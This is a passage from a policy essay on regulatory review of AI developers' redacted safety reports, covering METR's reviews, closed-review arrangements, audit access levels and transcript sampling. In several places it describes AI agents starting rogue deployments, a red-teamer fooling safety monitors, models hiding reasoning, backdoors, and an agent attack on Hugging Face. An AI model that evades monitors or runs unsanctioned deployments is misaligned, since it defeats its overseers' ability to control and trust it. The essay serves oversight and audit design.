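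Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions on four criteria. The first was scope, or how much Anthropic had removed and of what kind. METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR thought it valuable to confirm this publicly because it gave readers some assurance that Anthropic hadn't altered the rest of the text.

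The second criterion, justification, was whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for removing passages. Anthropic gave two reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that the removed passages fitted them. The third criterion was the balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency, which METR thought was reasonable. METR had the impression that disclosing any of the passages would have either brought a marginal benefit for transparency or safety, or done harm.

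The fourth criterion was materiality, which METR defined as whether a redaction mattered to its disagreements with the report. It found two sets of redacted details material to its assessment. One was Anthropic's estimate of the increase in "effective compute" used to train Opus 4. (Effective compute measures how much computation it would have taken to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it counts better methods as well as more hardware.) The other was information about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic's case depended on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and on its conclusions about Opus 4 also holding for Opus 4.1.

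METR thought Anthropic was right to redact these details but recommended that it summarise them. The final public report therefore disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute, and gave some information about how the two Opus models differed. A developer can thus be right to withhold a material passage, but it should give the reader something in its place.

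The replacement gave the public little information, though. It disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of effective compute, but not the estimate itself, which METR could not verify directly. Readers were relying on METR's judgement of a figure from Anthropic.

METR found that the redactions were justified on balance. It also agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, although it had three significant and nine minor criticisms of the argument. An earlier draft of its review had six significant and 17 minor criticisms, but Anthropic had since addressed many of METR's points. The review had limits that matter to a regulator who wants to copy it. METR had planned to interview employees to check the company's answers to the checklist, but interviewed only one. Anthropic also had the right to inspect the review before publication, although it changed nothing. METR reported its own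 impression of the harm from disclosure, whereas a regulator should make the developer explain the harm for each redacted passage.

### How the reviews changed in 2026

METR used the same four criteria for the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found fault with some of Anthropic's labels. In a public statement about that report, Anthropic had committed to redacting commercial information only where no "commensurate public benefit" would justify revealing it. That test is stricter than California's law, which lets a developer redact a trade secret without weighing the public benefit.

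METR also had to reword one of its minor criticisms because the original revealed too much about how training had changed between two models. It disclosed the rewording and said the missing information didn't affect its major conclusions. A review of secret material can reveal some of that material, so a regulator may have to publish a redacted version of its decision on the 40 redactions.

METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI systems could automate scientific research, including research on AI. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on redactions in that section, but the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence that Anthropic had left out from the start, including a survey of 16 employees. METR saw some of that evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

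The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Anthropic also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use.

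Anthropic could veto METR's reviews for most of 2026. It held that right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing from it. By the time that review came out in October, Anthropic had announced different terms for future work. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company will give evaluators deep access to safety information that it cannot publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

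METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, had far heavier redactions. It was METR's own study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so this time the redactions were in METR's text. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. A developer filling in the third step of the itemised method will sometimes have the same difficulty, and can then give the regulator a full description and the public a vaguer one.

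Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

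He may be right about some of the passages, but this argument would make nearly every valuable research secret count as a safety secret too. A developer that used it freely would never have to show that a passage had commercial value, or accept that the public's interest in safety might outweigh that value. A regulator should therefore assess the two grounds separately. On the safety ground, it should ask how much each passage would speed up a rival, given what the rival already knows.

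The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So METR was able to publish a disagreement with Anthropic even though Anthropic controlled the redactions.

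### Hattingh's procedure and its cost

METR could criticise a redaction but could not make Anthropic restore the text. Hattingh wants the state to have that power. Writing in September 2025 about bills then before four state legislatures, he proposed a procedure with four steps:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the attorney general, with a justification.
2. The attorney general evaluates them against the legal standard.
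3. If the attorney general wants to challenge a trade secret claim, the developer gets a hearing and can suggest other ways to disclose enough.
4. The developer's document comes out in an updated version.

The third step would probably settle most disputes, because a developer that refuses to publish a passage may be willing to publish a paraphrase. Hattingh leaves legislators to decide whether the review is compulsory, how much of the burden of proof falls on the developer, and whether an independent body does the job instead of the attorney general. He also proposes a public-interest exception for some real trade secrets. He notes that companies already have to defend secrecy claims under some state rules on fracking and under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, which also let members of the public petition for a challenge.

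Illinois chose to rely on private auditors. Hattingh was sceptical of a similar arrangement in the earlier bills. Settling ambiguous trade secret claims takes evidence and argument, and he doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer, with a much broader job to do, would have the interest or expertise for it.

The obvious objection is that developers would have to justify every redaction and officials would have to read the justifications. In the chemicals programme, thousands of cases were still waiting for review despite the 90-day limit. EPA lists 17,364 cases as under review, but its other figures imply 7,520, since it counts 25,027 cases in total, of which it decided 10,693 and found that 6,814 needed no decision. The agency also gave itself two extra years, until February 2026, to review claims about chemicals already on the market, and computer problems delayed many of its final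 decisions in 2024.

Hattingh thinks that his changes would not overburden AI companies, partly because a developer's own view of its redactions would stand until someone contested it. There would also be far fewer secrecy claims to review than there are for chemicals. If five large developers each published four reports a year, with 40 redactions in each, an official would have 800 redactions to review. At two hours each, that would take 1,600 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The true figure might well be lower, because the report on Opus 4.6 had only five redactions.

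The objection is stronger for test transcripts. At two hours each, justifying the withholding of all 2,000 transcripts in the invented case would take 4,000 hours, with much of that time going to repeating the same reasons. The regulator could instead let the developer give reasons by category, as US courts sometimes allow in a Vaughn index. The regulator could then check a few transcripts from each category.

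A two-hour review of each redaction also requires an official who can tell whether a training method is new. Few regulators employ many such people, and a quick review by one of them is more useful than a slow review by someone without that expertise.

### Sorting the 40 redactions

The regulator in the invented case works through the developer's 40 entries and reaches these results:

| Ground claimed | Redactions | Stand | Stand, but need a summary | Fail | Real secrets that matter to safety |
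|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | 30 | 18 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Misuse | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal privilege | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The 25 redactions that stand hide details such as supplier prices, the layout of a security system and a contractor's name. The developer has shown that this information is secret and that disclosing it would do harm, and a reader can follow the safety argument without it.

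The developer's reasons for nine more redactions are sound, but these redactions leave readers unable to follow the argument. One of them, redaction 12, hides the ratio of computing power. The report relies on the new model being only modestly larger than the last, and readers can't tell what "modestly" means without the number. The developer could publish a range. Two others cover passages on misuse that quote a model's answers about pathogens. Readers need to know how often the safeguards failed, which the developer can disclose without printing the answers.

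Four claims to secrecy fail. Two cover information that was already public. The developer's chief executive had mentioned the cost of a training run in an interview, and its own researchers had published a testing method. The third claim covers an admission that a test ran late and on an outdated version of the model. The admission is embarrassing, but no competitor could make money from it. The fourth covers a timeline of an incident, which the developer calls privileged because one of its lawyers edited it, but the timeline consists of facts from engineers' logs and contains no legal advice.

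Two passages remain. One describes a training technique that makes the model more capable but makes its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. The other explains a new test that the whole low-risk conclusion depends on. Any competitor who learned the test's basic idea could copy it. The developer has proved that both passages are valuable trade secrets, so more scrutiny of its secrecy claims won't help. The regulator has tried to write summaries, but a summary vague enough to protect either secret is too vague for a reader to judge the risk. The regulator therefore has to decide whether safety is a good enough reason to publish the passages anyway.

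## Inspecting the evidence in closed review

The regulator in the invented case needs to check whether the developer is right about the two remaining passages before it decides whether to publish them. If the new test doesn't measure what the developer thinks it measures, the low-risk conclusion fails regardless of who can read about the test. The regulator also has to compare 2,000 transcripts with the summary results. It will do this work in closed review, so it must choose who reads the material, where they read it, and whether they also need to use the model.

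### Where the reading takes place

If the regulator holds its own copy, its staff can search the report, compare it with another developer's, and reread a passage six months later in light of an incident. They can take whatever notes they like, and the developer doesn't learn which pages interest them. But a regulator that keeps the full reports of five developers is a more attractive target than any one of the five, and one break-in could expose all their secrets. With only a document, the staff also can't rerun a test or see how the model behaves without its filters.

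A secure reading room, run by the regulator or a neutral host, limits the damage from a leak because the documents stay in one place. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries use for sensitive inspections, including escorts, personnel screening, accounts that expire automatically and records of which files each visitor opened. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement called a clean room. If readers can take out only notes that a security officer has checked, a dishonest reader can leak what she remembers but not the whole file. That officer should work for the regulator rather than the developer, because the notes show what the reader found suspicious. The disadvantage is that a reader probably can't run her own software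 over 2,000 transcripts or ask a colleague about an odd result while in the room.

When the review takes place on the developer's premises, the developer controls the building, the computers and often the reviewer's notes. (Illinois lets developers forbid their auditors to take any.) In return, the reviewer may get to use things that the developer would never send out, such as the model's weights, and the engineers who ran the tests are nearby. A leak would probably do the developer the least harm here, since the files stay in the building. But the reviewer can't easily tell whether the developer is watching her screen. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop a company from observing or influencing the auditor's tests, which is hard to guarantee on the company's own machines. The reviewer also leaves without the evidence, so the regulator should make the developer preserve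 exactly what she saw. Otherwise, if the developer later disputes what a transcript contained, the regulator will have only her recollection.

The regulator can also have an independent expert read the material and report only the conclusions. The expert can work in any of these settings, on terms the regulator sets, and discloses only a few sentences, such as "The test supports the conclusion, but only for tasks shorter than a day." Very few people learn the secret, but a leak could still be expensive. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who reviews several AI companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. The bigger problem is that the regulator can't check the expert's reasoning. An expert can judge a test but has no authority to decide whether the developer broke the law, and an official who signs that decision without having read the evidence may have trouble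 defending it in court. The arrangement therefore suits narrow technical questions, and the regulator should keep the right to read the material itself.

Software may eventually make some of these compromises unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure enclaves, sealed areas inside a computer chip, to run evaluations without revealing either side's secrets to the other. So far this has worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

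In the invented case, the regulator keeps its own copy of most of the report. It moves the pathogen answers and the two trade secrets to a reading room, where three named officials may see them. It also sends an expert to the developer's premises to try the new test.

### How much access a question needs

When evaluators run tests themselves rather than read about them, developers give them very different amounts of access. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they get. They combine these parts into three levels of access.

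- At Access Level 1, evaluators have "black-box" access. They send the model prompts and read its answers, along with the reasoning it wrote out first. They can switch filters off and try a version that the developer never trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer gives them outline information, such as which topics it excluded from the training data. This suits minor updates and models that pose a low risk.
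- At Access Level 2, "grey-box" access, evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. The developer describes its own testing methods in detail. Charnock and colleagues recommend this for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, and think developers could offer it today.
- At Access Level 3, "white-box" access, evaluators can inspect and change the model's internal activity while it works. The developer also hands over its full internal test reports and transcripts. This suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results.

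The first two levels allow at least 20 working days, and the third allows more. In practice, outside evaluators of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

Deeper access matters most when the dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a particular question about a pathogen once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks it 200 times has only about a 2% chance of seeing that answer, and may well conclude that the model is safe. With access to the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, she can estimate how likely a given answer is without having to see it. Some problems, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off), can escape black-box testing even when the evaluator knows a lot about how the developer trained the model.

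Charnock and colleagues connect their levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. In their interpretation, which is not the Commission's, Level 1 is the minimum that the Code requires, Level 2 is the current state of the art, and Level 3 goes beyond it. They found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed commercial model. The Commission can ask for the weights under Article 2 of Regulation 2026/1755, so its powers reach at least as far as Level 3.

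The three levels are a rough guide for a regulator, because the thing it most needs may sit at a high level for one kind of access and need none of another. The 2,000 transcripts belong to Level 3, yet someone who only wants to know whether they match the report doesn't have to touch the model. Charnock and colleagues do allow developers to mix levels. In the invented case, the regulator has three questions, and each needs a different mixture:

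1. Do the transcripts match the summary results? This takes Level 3 information and no model access. Reading all 2,000 within 20 working days would take four people.
2. Does the new test work? The expert needs the full method and Level 1 access, including a version of the model without filters, so that she can run the test again and see whether small changes to it produce different results.
3. How far does the secret training technique make the model's written reasoning unreliable? The expert would want the training records and versions of the model from before and after the developer applied the technique. She might also need Level 3 access, to compare the reasoning that the model writes with what is going on inside it.

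Even a reviewer with deep access may still be relying on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. An auditor at the lowest level takes most of the company's statements at face value, while an auditor at the highest assumes that the company may be trying to deceive her.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
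|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
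| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or that several parties carry out together | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year. The two higher levels were not yet feasible, partly because they require reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing power.

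A regulator should aim for something like AAL-2 when a developer's safety conclusion depends on evidence that nobody else can see. At that level, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests to check that it ran them as described, and they interview staff about whether it follows its policies in practice. At AAL-1, the regulator would still have little more than the developer's word for the summary results. A large developer could also easily afford an AAL-2 audit.

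### Choosing the expert

Few people can judge a new way of testing a frontier model, and many of them work or have worked for a frontier developer, or own shares in one. Articles 3 and 4 of Regulation 2026/1755 set out how the European Commission is to find independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

Under Article 4, the Commission normally publishes a call for expressions of interest with its selection criteria. It can keep suitable applicants on a standing list and pick from it without another competition, which will matter when it needs someone within days. It can also use the EU's ordinary procurement rules or directly appoint members of the scientific panel, an expert group the AI Act created to advise on general-purpose models.

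Under Article 3, the Commission must assess an expert's independence by considering whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the expert had with that developer or any other over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Contracts with rivals count, presumably because an expert paid by one AI company may have reasons to be hard on another. Earlier appointments by the Commission count too, although the Regulation doesn't specify whether they help or hurt a candidate. Each expert makes a declaration of interest and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

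None of this automatically disqualifies anyone. The Commission has to "take into account" a contract from eight months ago, but it could still appoint the expert. That flexibility is probably necessary. METR, for example, doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* page discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. A rule against such agreements would exclude some of the people who know most about these models.

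As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company and that everyone else on the team should disclose any they have. They would still let someone who recently left a frontier developer do a specific technical job under the lead auditor's direction. A regulator could copy this by having a former engineer explain how a training technique works, while someone without that history judges what it means for safety.

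Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person has proper information security or can use someone else's. A university professor with a shared office could find this requirement hard to meet, which is another reason to offer a reading room. Experts must keep the material confidential and secure, and the EU's general duty of professional secrecy still binds them after the work ends. The developer may comment on the choice of expert. The Commission may end an appointment if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert's security lapses, or if the developer clearly proves that the expert never met the criteria.

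Article 3 does not restrict where the expert works next. Someone could spend three months reading how a developer trains its models and then join a competitor. She could not lawfully disclose what she had read, but she might still steer her new employer away from an experiment she knew had failed. The same Regulation is stricter about the outside lawyers and experts who read confidential files for an accused developer. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for that developer or another company in its market within three years of the investigation. The Commission could put a similar clause in its experts' contracts, though a long ban on industry work would put off some good candidates.

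### NASA and the Toyota source code

The US government ran a large closed review of a company's secret software in 2010. Drivers had been reporting that their Toyotas accelerated by themselves, and the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA engineers whether the electronics that control the throttle could be responsible. The engineers reported their findings in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

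The software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010, mainly on the code for the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. According to NASA's appendix on the arrangements, Toyota controlled both sites where the team worked. One was on the seventh floor of a Toyota building in Torrance, California, and the other was in a law firm's offices in San Jose. The engineers agreed not to take source code or design documents off site. They used computers that Toyota supplied to NASA's specification, so they encrypted their own tools and interim results.

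The work followed a daily schedule of four meetings. At nine the two sides went over their plans, at one Toyota answered earlier questions, and at four NASA handed over new ones. At about six Toyota's engineers in California passed those questions to colleagues in Japan, who could work on them overnight, California time. NASA made more than 100 formal requests this way, and Toyota flew in specialists for a week or two at a time to answer them in person. A regulator reading its own copy in its own offices would have waited far longer for answers, but under this arrangement Toyota learned every evening exactly what NASA was looking for.

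NASA reported that it had unrestricted access to the design, the source code and the engineers. It examined more than 280,000 lines of code for any way the software could open the throttle without the driver and leave no error record, and found none. It could not monitor activity inside the engine computer's hardware, and it excluded some possible timing faults from its review. NASA wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", since no reasonable amount of testing can prove that such a complex product has no errors.

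Other experts gained access to the code during later litigation. Two experts for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit about a crash involving a 2005 Camry, had reviewed the source code and Toyota's engineering process, and both concluded that the system was defective and dangerous (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

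The experts thought that NASA had missed some things and had received wrong information about others. Their clearest example was error protection in the computer's memory. Electrical disturbances can flip a bit in memory and change a stored number, and some hardware detects and repairs such errors. Koopman (2014), one of the plaintiffs' two experts, says NASA credited the 2005 Camry with this protection, apparently because Toyota had told NASA it was there. Ladkin (2013), in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, took the testimony of the other expert, Michael Barr, to show that the car's control board had no such protection.

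NASA had also concluded that the software protected the throttle variables by storing several copies of each. The plaintiffs' side found critical variables with no second copy. They said NASA had been told that the program used less than half of its stack, an area of memory for temporary data, when in fact the stack could overflow and overwrite other data. Koopman points out that NASA analysed the software on the main processor but not on a second chip that monitored it. This was a serious omission, because one of NASA's two hypothetical explanations for the acceleration was a main processor fault that the monitoring system failed to detect.

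These criticisms come from experts hired by the plaintiffs, and a jury's verdict is not a scientific finding. They don't prove that software caused the accidents that other Toyota drivers reported, and Koopman doesn't claim that anyone at Toyota deliberately misled NASA. He also mentions a tight timeline and limited information. But if he and Barr are right about the memory, NASA had all the source code it wanted and still made a mistake, because it accepted a statement about the hardware. Reading more code would not have exposed the error, and somebody needed to look up the chip's specifications or test a chip.

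NASA had about the deepest access possible to the main program, comparable to white-box access to an AI model. But its assurance about the memory was no better than AAL-1, because it relied on the company's word. The regulator in the invented case could make the same mistake if it inspected the model in great detail but took the developer's word that customers use that version. Its expert should list every fact she knows only from the developer, then try to verify the ones that the safety conclusion depends on.

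### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR could not have answered this question from public information, because it concerned what the companies do with AI internally.

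Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its systems were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which secrets METR could disclose, and then wrote one public report covering all four.

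METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have made it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

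Part of this conclusion depended on confidential information about the companies' models. Monitoring an AI agent is much easier if the agent has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. METR learned enough about the architecture of each company's most capable model to state that none could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. It reported this safety finding without revealing to competitors how any of the models works.

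METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Reviewers can check a model's architecture against design documents, but it's much harder to verify that a company never did something. Anthropic had to revise its answer to a similar question in 2025 after METR asked for more detail.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model to test the company's safeguards. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but had planned the attacks in private notes. The monitors can read a model's reasoning, and if they had been able to read those notes in the same way, they would have caught the attacks almost immediately. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to carry out such attacks successfully.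 A written description of the monitoring software would probably not have revealed the weakness or why it mattered less than it seemed.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. METR openly stated that it gave them considerable control in other ways. Any company could leave the project without public notice until it had approved the release of its information, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and then withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

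METR depends on good relations with the companies and acknowledged that this affected its judgement calls. It objected to redactions only when the stakes were fairly high, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main argument. It still stood by its conclusions. A regulator should expect the same pressures on any expert who hopes to work with a company again.

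A regulator with legal powers doesn't have to let a developer withdraw quietly or keep it willing to continue. It could still adopt METR's method of reviewing several companies together. An official who has seen how four developers monitor their agents will quickly notice if the fifth does much less, whereas someone who reviews only one company has little to compare it with. METR has since used private access for the more urgent task of investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

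### Whether the public can trust a review it cannot see

Critics can fairly object that closed review replaces trust in a developer with trust in a regulator, and that the public can't check either one. The Toyota investigation supports them. When the US government released its results in February 2011, the Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause of unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. NASA had claimed only that it had found no evidence of one, and one of the leaders of its team used that narrower wording in the press release from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2011). People who heard only LaHood would have thought that NASA had ruled out an electronic cause.

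Outsiders had difficulty correcting that impression. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained three months later that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. The apparent mistakes came to light more than two years afterwards, and only through a lawsuit in which experts could read the code and had a strong incentive to look for faults in it.

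Closed review is especially likely to hide mistakes that favour the developer. A developer can go to court if the regulator is too harsh, but it has no reason to point out that a decision was too lenient. The public would have reason to object, but it can't see the evidence. Critics of secret reviews are therefore right to worry about regulators that are friendly to the developer, rushed or lacking in expertise.

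The objection is a better reason to have other people check the reviewer than to skip the review. Without a review, the public has only the word of the developer, which sells the product. Publishing everything would let outsiders check the work, but it would also reveal the pathogen answers. There are several ways to check the reviewer without releasing the secrets.

The regulator can publish a good deal about how it worked: who the experts were, what interests they declared, how many hours they spent, where they worked, and what they requested but did not receive. It can also show when it revised its conclusions. METR published both the original and updated versions of its *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), each with an appendix explaining the review process and the differences between the versions. Such details can't establish that a conclusion is right, but they can expose a weak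 review, such as one in which a single person reached a finding in two days without using the model.

A second reviewer can repeat part of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body read the unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they want several teams, chosen independently of each other. A smaller version would take little work. Suppose the first expert in the invented case overlooked a serious problem in 2% of the 2,000 transcripts, or 40 of them. A second expert who rereads 100 at random has about an 87% chance of drawing at least one of the 40. She also has to recognise the problem, so she should not have trained in the same laboratory as the first expert or read the first expert's notes.

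The regulator can also appoint someone to argue against the developer inside the closed review. The judges in *Vaughn v. Rosen* worried about the lack of such an opponent. NASA's review lacked one too, since Toyota's engineers attended every day to explain the system but nobody attended on behalf of the drivers. In the invented case, the regulator appoints an engineer who has signed the same confidentiality terms as the other experts. It gives her the full version, a week with the transcripts and the right to question the developer's staff, and instructs her to make the best case she can that the model is not low-risk.

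## Checking that the evidence is complete and authentic

A closed review covers only what the developer hands over. The engineer whom the regulator appointed to argue against the developer can question anything in the 2,000 transcripts, but not a test she has never heard of. The regulator therefore has to find out whether anything is missing and whether the records it received are true accounts of what happened.

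### What the register has to contain

The developer in the invented case says its evidence register is complete. The regulator can check this only if each entry is detailed enough to compare with other records. An entry should give at least a serial number, the name of the test, the exact model version, the start and finish times, who ran the test, the machine used and the location of the transcript.

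The register should include tests that crashed, were stopped halfway or were run more than once. Suppose a test gives a worrying result half the time. A developer that runs it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one reassuring result. If the developer registers only that run, the report will be misleading even though every entry in the register is true.

The testing software should assign serial numbers automatically, because anyone who compiles the list by hand can renumber it. If the software has assigned 2,140 numbers and the register has 2,000 entries, the developer has to explain the 140 that are missing. Most may be runs in which engineers were trying out a new test, and the regulator can check a few to confirm this.

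Ideally, the developer registers a test before running it, because people who already know the results may not report the tests that went badly. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

### How many transcripts to read

Reading all 2,000 transcripts would take 500 hours, so the regulator would like to read fewer. Suppose 20 of them show a problem, such as the model concealing an action when the report claims it never did. The regulator draws transcripts at random, without drawing any of them twice. The chance that the first one is clean is 1,980 in 2,000. If it is, 1,979 of the remaining 1,999 are clean, and so on. The chance of finding at least one bad transcript in a sample of n is therefore:

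P = 1 − (1980/2000) × (1979/1999) × … × ((1981 − n)/(2001 − n))

With n = 277, the last fraction is 1704/1724 and the product is 0.0499, so P is just over 95%. With n = 276, P is 94.9%, so 277 is the smallest sample that reaches 95%. For a register of N transcripts of which K are bad, the general formula is P = 1 − C(N − K, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

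The regulator has to decide how rare a problem it wants to catch, because the sample grows quickly as the problem gets rarer:

| Bad transcripts among 2,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 143 | 36 hours |
| 20 | 277 | 69 hours |
| 10 | 517 | 129 hours |
| 5 | 901 | 225 hours |
| 1 | 1,900 | 475 hours |

If all 277 transcripts turn out clean, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 20 in the register are bad, but it can't conclude that none are. A random sample is a good way to check whether the summary results are roughly accurate, but it would probably miss a single transcript in which the model gave someone a working recipe for a pathogen. To find such a transcript, the regulator should search all 2,000 with software and have people read the riskiest ones.

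The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every bad transcript she reads. If she notices only half of them, the chance of finding one in a sample of 277 falls from 95% to about 76%.

A developer can dilute its register with trivial tests, deliberately or not. If it added 18,000 of them, the same 20 bad transcripts would be one in a thousand, and the regulator would need to read about 2,780. The regulator can avoid this by sampling each kind of test separately. It should also draw the sample itself, after the developer has handed over the final register, and ask for the files within hours so that nobody has time to edit them.

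### Tests that are not in the register

Now suppose the developer ran 2,020 tests and left the 20 bad ones off the register. The regulator has no chance of finding any of those 20, whether it samples 277 transcripts or reads every one on the register. In the formula, K is now 0, so the two numbers of combinations are equal and P is 1 − 1 = 0. The sampling might even do harm, since a clean result would give the regulator unwarranted confidence.

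To find missing tests, the regulator needs to start from some other record and check it against the register. Financial auditors who suspect that a company has left sales out of its accounts similarly pick delivery notes and look for the matching entries. When they want to know whether recorded sales are real, they start from the entries and look for the delivery notes. Drawing 277 transcripts from the register is like this second check, so it can't reveal tests that were left off the register.

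Computing logs are probably the closest thing to a complete record of the tests a developer ran. A large developer shares its processors among many teams, and the software that allocates them normally records each job, who started it and how long it ran. Suppose the tests in the developer's register add up to 40,000 processor-hours, but the logs show 46,000 hours charged to the safety testing team over the same months. The regulator can pick some of the jobs behind the extra 6,000 hours and ask to see their output. Many will be crashed runs or debugging, but any complete test among them should have been in the register.

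Checking job logs works better for finding big tests than small ones. Asking a model a few hundred questions may take minutes, which is easy to miss in a log that covers thousands of jobs a day. Someone could also run a safety test under another project's name. The logs show that a job ran but usually not what the model did in it. The developer also keeps the logs itself, though if it rents computers from a cloud company, that company may have separate billing records.

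The regulator can supplement the logs with other traces of a test. Contractors who grade a model's answers send invoices. Engineers write messages about surprising results, and staff usually present the important ones to management in slides. A developer could quite easily leave a test off the register, but would find it much harder to remove every trace of it. The regulator should order the developer to preserve all these records at the start of the review, since many companies delete logs and messages after a few weeks.

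### Assurance checklists

Some facts leave no record. For example, if a developer never trained its model to hide its reasoning, its logs will have no entry showing this. The regulator can ask the developer to state such a fact in writing, signed by a named person.

METR introduced what it calls an assurance checklist in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's test results might have been misleading for reasons that only OpenAI could know. METR reported that OpenAI's answers to the checklist made it more confident that the results were not misleading.

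METR's evaluation of a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, includes a summary of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI stated, among other things, that:

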